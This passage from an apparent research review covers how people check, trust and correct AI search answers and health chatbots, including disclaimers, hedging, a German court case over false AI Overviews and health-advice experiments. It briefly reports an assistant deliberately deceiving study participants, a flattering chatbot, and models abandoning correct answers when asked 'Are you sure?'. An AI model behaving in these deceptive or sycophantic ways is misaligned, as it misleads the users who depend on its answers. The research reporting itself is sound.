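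The findings on behavior are less consistent. Highlighting led car buyers to ask more questions, but in Li and Aral's experiment it led people to click less and spend less time on the results. This may be because the car buyers had to make a choice, and a number marked in red made that harder, while people who only had to rate a text could give it a lower score and move on. If so, highlighting would help most when someone needs the specific fact it marks.

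Highlighting also looks less useful when it shows a model's actual confidence scores, which are sometimes wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Participants could open links or search the web. The researchers showed the model's uncertainty as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. A control group saw none of these. The researchers did not select examples where the scores were accurate.

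None of the three uncertainty displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because the unshaded words seemed reliable. Showing a score for each reasoning step made people check less outside the tool, which suggests that they treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up.

### Hedging in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in its wording. In the 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and Vorvoreanu, participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw some AI answers begin with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems" agreed with the AI 74.8 percent of the time and answered 72.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those who saw no hedging agreed with it 80.9 percent of the time and answered 63.9 percent correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but"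 had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

People without any AI got 74.2 percent right. Hedging therefore undid most of the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time, but didn't make it helpful. It also increased checking only modestly. People in the group with first-person hedging said they had searched the internet for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. Among people with no AI, the figure was 93 percent, so having an AI answer reduced searching much more than hedging increased it.

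Whether people check an answer depends heavily on the exact words that introduce it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people accepted a model's answer to a trivia question, instead of looking it up, 4 percent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 percent with "I'm completely sure it's". With the neutral "I would answer it's", the rate was 68 percent, so "pretty sure" seems to have come across as a mild warning. The rates are all multiples of 4 percent, which suggests that each is based on about 25 judgments, so only the large differences mean much.

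If people respond this strongly to hedges, the value of a hedge depends on how reliably it marks wrong answers. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" would make people more discerning if they appeared mostly on wrong answers. Hedges placed at random would lead people to look up right and wrong answers equally often, and a model that never hedges gives them no help in deciding what to check.

### General warnings and specific ones

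A notice that AI can make mistakes is the easiest cue for a company to add, but the evidence that it works is weak. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how the students used its advice. The review also covers an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI, and some groups became more confident after choosing badly.

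Telling people where an AI tends to fail looks more promising than a warning that applies to every answer, which doesn't help them decide which answers to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people notice its errors in three kinds of task.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a longer warning in an experiment with 500 people. A control group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models, with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some read cards about risks specific to health, and some also read about how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations about health and rated their trust in AI for health information.

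The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general ones. Adding an explanation of how the models work had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The cards also reduced people's preference for AI over ordinary search for medical questions by 0.29 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on their preference for AI as emotional company.

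People who read the cards felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on AI than the control group did (an average of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97). Many wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Some didn't think the warnings applied to them. One participant, who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, suspected that this was why the examples looked worse than their own experience.

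Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the cards led anyone to check an answer or reject a wrong one. The drop in trust may still have been an improvement for some participants. In the control group, people who knew the least about language models trusted them the most, and the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. But the cards took far longer to read than a one-line notice, and ordinary users would probably skip them.

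A disclaimer doesn't necessarily protect the organization that posts it. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Friendly chatbots

A friendly tone might make people less inclined to check a chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave half their participants a warm chatbot, which began each answer with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further. The other half got the same answers in a neutral style. Each chatbot was wrong on three of the six questions.

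The chatbot's warm tone had no detectable effect on whether people looked at other websites. But when the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if its tone was warm. The study had only 199 participants, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly higher odds to almost four times as high. Warmth seems to have increased agreement with right answers by about as much, although that result was not quite statistically significant. If both effects are real, warmth made people more likely to trust the chatbot's answers but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

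People who got the neutral version rated it fairly warm too, at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm version. The experiment therefore compared a friendly chatbot with a very friendly one, and a colder style might have made more difference. Different kinds of friendliness may also have different effects. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Pak and colleagues, which found that a polite AI made people less susceptible to its false answers.

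### Who checks

Checking appears to depend more on the person than on the answer. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none of them, and the other 54 for some. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a majority of participants never opened a link, and many of the rest opened one every time they could.

Errors alone did not prompt people to check. Yazan and colleagues found that participants were no more likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked links 27.9 percent of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation and 28.2 percent when it gave a right one. This comparison, which the large browsing studies lack, suggests that people don't usually sense that an answer is wrong and look for a better one. But both teams chose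 difficult questions with plausible wrong answers, so more obvious errors might prompt more checking. In the video study by Møller and colleagues, a minority of participants did start to watch the relevant passage more often once the assistant began to deceive them.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether participants checked answers. Participants who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit other websites and sent the chatbot more messages. But the researchers measured trust after the questions, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

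Li and Aral, however, found that people with greater trust in AI answers clicked on the results more but spent less time on them. As with the conflict between surveys and browsing records, the findings may differ because the researchers counted different clicks, either those within the AI answer or those on other websites.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt familiar with the subject agreed with it more and got fewer answers right. They may have recognized a plausible name and taken that as confirmation. The questions made this mistake easy. For example, one asked which individual animal has killed the most people. The chatbot said the mosquito, but the correct answer was a particular tigress. Participants rated their own familiarity, so real expertise might have helped.

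Experience with AI has mixed effects. Yazan and colleagues found that people who often used chatbots knew more about them but also trusted them more. Those who knew more were better at avoiding wrong answers but were not clearly more likely to visit other websites, so they may simply have been better at judging what they read. Li and Aral also found more trust among frequent AI users and people who had worked in technology.

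It is unclear whether people who understand AI better trust it less. Zhou and colleagues found that they do, and Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who understood AI less were more receptive to it because it seemed magical to them. These findings don't necessarily contradict those on frequent users, since someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works. But Zhou and colleagues measured understanding with only two quiz questions, and Yazan and colleagues had people rate their own knowledge.

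There is less evidence on education. Li and Aral found that people with a college degree trusted AI answers more than people without one, and that Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did. Adding links raised trust more in the less trusting groups, people without a degree and Democrats. These findings don't show which groups check answers more often or catch more errors.

People who do check may find the same error elsewhere. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably largely because the researchers had deliberately picked wrong answers that were common in search results. Participants who opened other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the difference was clear only when the first chatbot had been right, so there was no good evidence that a second AI helped people correct a wrong answer.

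### The costs of checking

Checking takes time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who clicked a link spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 for those who didn't. When Theta was wrong, clicking was associated with a gain in accuracy of about 13 percentage points. If 9 percent of answers were wrong, as in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, and clicking saved people from 13 percent of those errors, they would have to check about 87 answers to avoid one mistake, which would take almost an hour and a half at an extra minute each. The calculation is rough, because the questions were unusually hard and clicking was also associated with better results when Theta was right. But it shows why someone might reasonably check the dose of a medicine but not the year a museum opened.

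Cues can also make a tool less pleasant to use. First-person hedging lowered people's willingness to depend on the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Car buyers rated their search experience 4.2 out of 5 without highlighting and 3.7 with red and green highlighting, though this difference could be due to chance. A company whose chatbot expresses more uncertainty may lose users to a competitor whose chatbot always sounds confident.

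The least visible harm is that people reject correct answers. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. This helped them when the answer was wrong, but they were also much more likely to reject correct answers.

How much this matters depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 30 percent of the answers were wrong, so strict readers did well. Suppose people behaved in the same way with 100 answers of which only nine were wrong:

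| What people had for checking | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Three paragraphs | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| AI explanation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Nothing (accept every answer) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

(Because of rounding, the first row doesn't add up exactly.)

Under these assumptions, people who accepted every answer would make fewer mistakes than people who checked answers against the article. In reality, readers would probably become less strict if they met fewer errors. Rejecting a right answer is also less serious than accepting a wrong one, because someone who rejects a right answer can search again and will often find it.

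## Whether checking and correction repair the belief

Searching again helps only if the second result is better than the first. In the health experiment by Bink and colleagues, people who opened search results were right more often than those who opened none. But participants chose whether to click, so opening the results may not have caused the difference. A fair test of checking would assign people at random to search or not.

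### Searching can make a false story more believable

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, conducted before Google launched AI Overviews. Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

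In the first study, 3,006 people received three articles each within 48 hours of publication. Encouraging people to search raised the share of "true" ratings for false articles by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30 percent to 36 percent. In each of the next three studies, participants rated an article before and after searching. One took place three to six months after publication, when more fact-checks might have appeared, and another used only articles about COVID-19. Like the first study, the fifth compared separate groups, but it required one group to search on Google.

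| Study | Comparison | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Same people, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

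(Changes are in percentage points. The increases for true articles in studies 2 and 4 could be chance.)

Searching made people more likely to believe both true and false articles. In studies 1 and 5, which used separate groups, belief in true articles rose slightly more than belief in false ones, so people did not become worse at telling them apart. In the other three studies, belief in false articles rose more. Those three had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so part of the change may come from being asked again. The evidence that searching increases belief in false articles is therefore strongest in studies 1 and 5.

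Study 2 comes closest to testing whether checking corrects a false belief. Among people who had wrongly rated an article true, 5.8 percent changed their rating to false or misleading after searching. Among those who had correctly rated it false, 17.6 percent changed their rating to true.

Poor search results probably explain much of this. In study 5, a browser extension recorded what Google returned, and the researchers rated the news sites using reliability scores from the company NewsGuard. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 15 percent for true articles. When at least a tenth of a person's results were unreliable, belief in the false articles was higher than in the group that did not search. When all the results came from very reliable sites, belief was neither higher nor lower than in that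 group. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't prove cause, because people's own queries helped determine their results.

Queries that reused the false article's wording were more likely to return unreliable sites. About 9 percent of queries consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77 percent of those returned an unreliable site when the article was false, compared with 21 percent of other queries. One false article predicted an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63 percent returned an unreliable result, compared with none of the searches for famine without that word. Someone who pastes a sentence from an AI search answer into Google to check it could run into the same problem.

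Loaded wording also changes AI Overviews. Ramsay (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, describes an ADM+S study in which queries that hinted at a conspiracy, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced notably different summaries than neutral queries did. Most summaries for the queries that hinted at a conspiracy rejected the theory, but usually without much explanation.

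Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated the credibility of false videos about the pandemic before and after searching online, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people already doubted the videos, though, so the search mostly strengthened a correct suspicion. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) found that successful searches tended to involve several queries and better results, but that design features meant to encourage better queries had limited effect.

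### When the second source repeats the first

A search can also fail because it finds the page where the error began. The people who traced Google's advice about eating rocks had an easy task because the source was satire. A false identity is harder to check because the person who invented it may also have written most of the web pages about it.

A criminal case from August 2026 shows how this can happen. Prosecutors allege that Daejon Love, a 35-year-old from Oregon, posed as a football player for the San Francisco 49ers and, with an accomplice, defrauded at least 26 women of more than $1.3 million. WSB-TV's *Man posing as NFL player may have dozens more catfishing victims* (2026) reported that investigators had since identified 35 more potential victims. The charges are still only accusations, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon notes in *Man Posing As San Francisco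 49er Charged* (2026).

Some victims became suspicious and looked Love up online, according to court documents quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), and search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a genuine 49ers player. The quoted passage doesn't establish that any particular victim saw an AI Overview or felt reassured by one. The AI Overview described in the article, which called Love a wide receiver for the team, comes from a screenshot that Love posted on Instagram. But when investigators searched for his name in January 2026, the results sometimes depicted him as a player, according to *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026).

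WSB-TV reported that the suspects used AI to manipulate Google's results, but the FBI affidavit that Cohen quotes attributes the false answers to Love's posts on social media. He had posted training videos in 49ers gear, and investigators found that he had also bought from companies that sell followers and likes. The alleged scheme didn't depend on AI Overviews, since it began in 2022, two years before they reached all American users.

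Cohen describes a screenshot in the complaint of a Google search for Love and the 49ers, which shows a link to the team's official roster among links to Love's own profiles. TMZ's *Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast* (2026) reports that one woman saw through him by checking the roster. Because Love could not edit the roster, it was a better test of his story than any number of profiles and videos he had made himself.

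Sources can also share an origin when a language model wrote them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots with search 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, which detects AI writing. Of the 26,266 cited pages, 19,154 had text they could extract, and Pangram rated about 16 percent of those as AI-written.

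| Chatbot | Share of cited pages rated AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true shares are probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31 percent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. The ChatGPT figure also appears to be a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract.

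An AI-written page may be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether these were. But agreement between such a page and an AI search answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. This risk is lower with well-known sites. The 25 most cited websites, which included Wikipedia and government sites, received about 24 percent of all citations but supplied only 2.9 percent of the pages rated AI-written.

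Some people skip the sources and question the chatbot instead. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, asking again usually produced the right figure, but only because the researchers had set it up to. In *Are You Sure?*, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested simple challenges such as "Are you sure?" on ten language models in 2023. The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time on average and became less accurate overall. These models are now old, and current ones may change their answers less often. But the result shows why a changed answer is poor evidence that the first one was wrong. A user who challenges a correct answer may end up believing a wrong one.

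### What a correction leaves behind

Even a reader who accepts a good correction may still reason from the error. In the classic 1994 experiment on this continued influence effect, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said there were cans of paint and gas cylinders in the closet where the fire had started. A later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Most people remembered the correction, but many still drew on the paint and gas when asked, for example, why there had been so much smoke. They did so less if the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. One interpretation is that people prefer a wrong explanation to no explanation.

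In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, to test corrections to misleading text written by ChatGPT. Most participants read an article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone, while a control group read something harmless. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory. The researchers measured the article's influence by comparing the groups' ratings. It influenced people about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

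In the first experiment, some people saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others first read a passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and invent facts. The passage lowered their general trust in AI, but neither it nor the disclaimer clearly reduced the article's influence.

The second experiment used a new article with invented experts and statistics, and a longer warning about AI. It also added a debunking after the article. This was a short text stating that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, followed by the main criticisms of the theory. The reported test statistics make it possible to estimate how much of the article's influence each measure removed:

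| Measure | Influence removed |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer after the article (experiment 1) | 10% |
| Warning about AI before the article (experiment 1) | 11% |
| Longer warning about AI before the article (experiment 2) | 30% |
| Debunking after the article (experiment 2) | 43% |
| Longer warning and debunking together (experiment 2) | 76% |

(The estimates assume groups of equal size. The first three could be zero.)

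Debunking left more than half of the influence in place. The combination left about a quarter, by the best estimate, although Spearing and colleagues say it eliminated the influence entirely because the remaining difference from the control group was small enough to be chance. The difference between 30 and 43 percent could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that debunking works better than a warning.

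The debunking may have been weak because it didn't answer each of the article's seven arguments. Spearing and colleagues note that detailed corrections generally work better, and that the average effect of corrections in earlier research was more than twice as large. A correction to an AI search answer can often be more specific than this one, since many errors concern a single date or name. On the other hand, participants had to read the correction, and they answered the questions about a minute later. The experiments can't show whether the correction would still have worked after a week, or whether the article's influence would have faded by then without it. Agreement with an economic theory is also partly a matter of opinion, so these results may not apply to plain factual errors.

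The best-known evidence that a correction can last comes from conversations with AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated. The effect had not faded when the researchers asked again after ten days and after two months.

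The chatbot could respond to each person's particular reasons, which a fixed text like the debunking by Spearing and colleagues cannot do. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true. But the researchers had instructed it to argue against a belief they already considered false. A person misled by an AI search answer has to suspect the error before they can start such a conversation, and a chatbot that makes the same error may defend it just as skillfully. The experiment shows that AI can correct beliefs people have held for years, so it could probably also correct a fresh mistake about a medicine or a museum, but the experiment doesn't show that people would ask it to.

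### Corrections that earlier readers never see

Unlike a newspaper article, an AI search answer has no fixed page where returning readers can find a correction note. Google can withdraw or improve an answer, as it did with some health summaries, but people who read the old version will learn of the change only if they search again and notice it. Google told The Conversation, in a statement that Ramsay reproduces, that when its features misinterpret web content, "we use those examples to improve our systems", which helps people who search later.

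A German court case documents one such error in unusual detail. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam" could get an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the company as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and associated it with unrelated firms. Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" after the company's name, so even someone with no suspicions might have come across the answer.

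The judgment by the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), sets out what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20 and 26 | Searches produce the false AI Overviews |
| February 2 | The publisher and its subsidiary complain by letter and email; Google replies that it can't process the email and refers them to an online form |
| February 10 | A search still produces a similar text |
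| February 24 | Google asks for more information |
| By the hearing on April 23 | New AI Overviews warn readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company |
| May 28 | The court issues an interim injunction |

The new text was a good correction by the standard of the warehouse experiment, because it offered another explanation, that a different company was the dubious one. But only people who searched again could see it, and someone who had decided in January not to order a magazine had little reason to look up the publisher again.

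Google argued that the links show users that the summary is based on other people's pages. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can compare the summary with those pages and generally know they need to, because they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that someone who makes a statement is not excused because users could disprove it with further research. It compared the AI Overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without the article. The text made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat AI Overviews as unreliable and check every link.

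Browsing records and experiments mostly support the court's view of how people read, although the judges reached it by legal reasoning, not from data. Few people open the cited sources, and the disclaimer that Spearing and colleagues tested made no clear difference. In this case, checking could have revealed the error to a careful reader, because a main cited source was a law firm's warning about another company and did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary. But someone reading hastily might have taken a lawyer's warning about a scam as confirmation.

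Google also argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the text had changed and users could no longer retrieve it. The court still granted most of what the companies had asked for, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's statements, which Vetrugno considers the unusual part of the decision (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The injunction forbids Google to repeat the claims but does not order it to tell earlier readers that the claims were false. In June, a Google spokesperson told Xpert.Digital that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that the company planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

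The court's account of the facts doesn't record how many people saw the January answers, or what they believed about the publisher after the text changed. Spearing and colleagues corrected an article they had prepared themselves, and Costello and colleagues worked with conspiracy theories that people already believed, so neither team followed users after a company fixed a real AI search error. Google is best placed to follow those users because it can tell which searches produced a faulty answer. Outside researchers could start with the experiments that plant errors. These already end by telling participants the truth, so researchers would need to add only one question, a week or a month later, about whether participants still believed the error.

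## Health: trust, decisions and harm

People who ask Google about a pregnancy or a new baby usually get an AI Overview. In April 2025, Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 questions based on real searches, and an Overview appeared for 84 percent of them. Nearly all of the answers were relevant, but the researchers were concerned about what the answers left out and how often they conflicted with another answer on the same page.

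### Conflicting answers and missing advice

Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet on 322 of the results pages. The researchers compared the two by hand and judged them inconsistent on 32 percent of those pages. The answers were direct opposites, such as "safe" and "unsafe", on only 1.8 percent of the pages. Numbers did not match on 18.7 percent, and another 11.8 percent had other differences, such as an age limit that only one answer gave. For questions beginning with "when", 57 percent of the pairs had mismatched numbers.

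The 32 percent suggests how often a reader could notice that something is wrong. It isn't an error rate, because Hu and colleagues did not check either answer against medical evidence. A conflict between two boxes on one page is a good reason to look further, but only about a fifth of the pages had both.

Just 11 percent of the AI Overviews mentioned consulting a health professional. Nine percent presented this as important or necessary, and the other 2 percent presented it only as an option. No agreed standard exists for which answers need this advice, and an answer about how long baby acne lasts may not. The researchers also wrote different versions of some yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is safe or unsafe for infants to have juice. Even for these, at most 21 percent of the AI Overviews clearly told people to consult someone.

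Google withholds some of the AI Overviews it generates. The researchers found 157 of these in the code of the results pages. About 16 percent had little relevance to the question, compared with 1 percent of the visible ones. The hidden answers also agreed with the featured snippet much less often, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccine material. The filter evidently catches some bad answers, so auditing everything the model writes would give Google a worse result than auditing only what people see.

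### The summaries Google withdrew

In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews on health. Its reporters ran searches and asked health organizations to review the results, according to Search Engine Journal. One AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

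Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with liver disease could therefore mistake an abnormal result for a healthy one and put off seeing a doctor (*Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The numbers could all have come from a good source, because the error was in what the summaries left out.

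According to Travel Tomorrow, Google replied that many of the examples came from "incomplete screenshots", and that the answers it could review linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended expert advice. The links to reputable sources are a weak defence, because in the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, the quality of the cited websites had almost no relation to whether the pages supported the answer. The answers Google reviewed may have recommended expert advice, but the answers about pregnancy and babies rarely did.

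Google then removed the AI Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both were gone. The Guardian found that similar searches, such as "lft reference range", could still produce an AI Overview. Storyboard18 reported that checks a few hours later found no overviews for those searches either, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode. Google told the Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals.

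Nobody can calculate an error rate from this investigation, because journalists look for failures and report the worst ones. But it does show that some errors went unnoticed until specialists read the answers. One was the advice to avoid fatty food with pancreatic cancer, which sounds like ordinary advice on healthy eating.

### Telling true health claims from false ones

Bink and colleagues' planted-error experiment showed that a wrong AI Overview can lower the share of people who answer a health question correctly. Researchers have since tested whether the format of an answer makes false health claims more believable. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) showed 405 people in Poland the same four texts as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two texts were true, including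 one saying that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The false ones promoted drinking one's own urine as a therapy and claimed that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
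| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format made no clear difference to how credible true texts seemed. But false texts seemed more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and more credible still in a forum post. So the problem is not specific to AI, and a person who leaves a chatbot to ask on a forum may be no better protected. The forum post may have seemed more credible partly because the poster's username suggested medical expertise.

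Even in the ChatGPT format, the average rating of the false texts was below the midpoint of the scale, so most people were not convinced. The experiment used only two false texts, and most participants were women recruited through a university. The result might not hold for subtler errors, such as a liver test range without the necessary context.

In another two experiments, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed participants a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o. For some participants, the researchers had altered important medical details in the AI version, in three places in the first experiment (338 students) and six in the second (563 online workers). These participants could spot the errors by comparing the two texts. The researchers also asked participants about their "learned dependency",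 a habit of relying on AI to solve problems.

People trusted the correct versions more than the altered ones in both experiments, but the difference was smaller among those who said they depended on AI. In the second experiment, people of average dependency trusted the correct version only about 0.2 points more on a five-point scale. Each extra point of dependency, also on a five-point scale, reduced the difference by 0.46. Taken literally, these figures mean that someone about half a point above average in dependency trusted both versions equally. Putting the key details in bold did not help.

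The wording of the questions may explain part of this result. In the second experiment, two of the four statements measuring trust were about AI tools in general, such as "I trust AI tools". A person who relies on AI every day could agree with that even after noticing six mistakes in one text. In the first experiment, the answers about trust and dependency overlapped so much that the questions may have measured the same attitude. The researchers also did not change how much anyone depended on AI, so the experiments can't show that using AI weakens people's judgment. People who read less carefully may simply rely on AI more.

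Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found no sign that frequent users are easier to fool. Among the 146 people who saw the false texts in the ChatGPT format, how often they used such tools had almost no relation to how credible they found the texts. This doesn't contradict the findings on dependency, because someone can use a chatbot daily and still check what it says. But it suggests that frequency of use is a poor way to identify those at risk.

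### Nurses and "AI nurses"

People trust a human professional somewhat more than an AI that gives the same advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had 1,502 American adults read advice to fictional patients. The advice supposedly came from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

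In two scenarios, one about eating eggs with high cholesterol and one about chest discomfort, participants rated the credibility of a human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5 on average. They rated ChatGPT's at 3.21 and an AI nurse's at 3.13, so describing an AI as a medical specialist did not make its advice more credible. The gap was smaller when participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice, with 3.36 out of 4 for the human nurse and about 3.2 for each AI.

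Whether advice matched people's expectations mattered about as much as who gave it. Some participants read unsurprising advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was also accurate but less expected, such as treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The less expected advice scored 0.20 points lower in the cholesterol scenario and 0.48 points lower in the chest discomfort scenario.

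All of this advice was accurate, so the experiment can't show how many people would accept an error. But it suggests that people who can't assess the medicine judge health advice by comparing it with what they already believe, and do so more strictly when the danger is greater. That would help them reject a strange false claim about urine, but not a familiar-sounding one about fatty food. It could also lead them to reject good advice that surprises them.

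Participants who were skeptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. The relationship was weak and did not appear for ChatGPT. If it is real, some of the people most open to a medical AI may be the least inclined to check its advice with a doctor.

### Choosing what care to seek

People can end up with the wrong answer even when the chatbot they use is capable of giving the right one. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

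When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out details that the model needed or failed to pick the right suggestion from its replies.

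For this reason, an audit that gives a chatbot complete, well-written questions will probably overstate how much it helps real users. Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, caution against drawing strong conclusions from research of this kind. Participants had to make a single decision about symptoms they did not have, whereas a real patient can return to the chatbot as the illness changes. The models in the British experiment are also now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

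### A month of AI advice before doctors' visits

Most of these experiments measure only ratings or answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, measured what happened to real patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in summer 2025, the hospital's booking system sent patients a link to a health chatbot for a randomly chosen half of the appointments with 117 doctors, about a day before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits. Another 62 doctors saw only patients without a link, so that the researchers could check whether the 117 doctors changed how they treated patients who hadn't received one.

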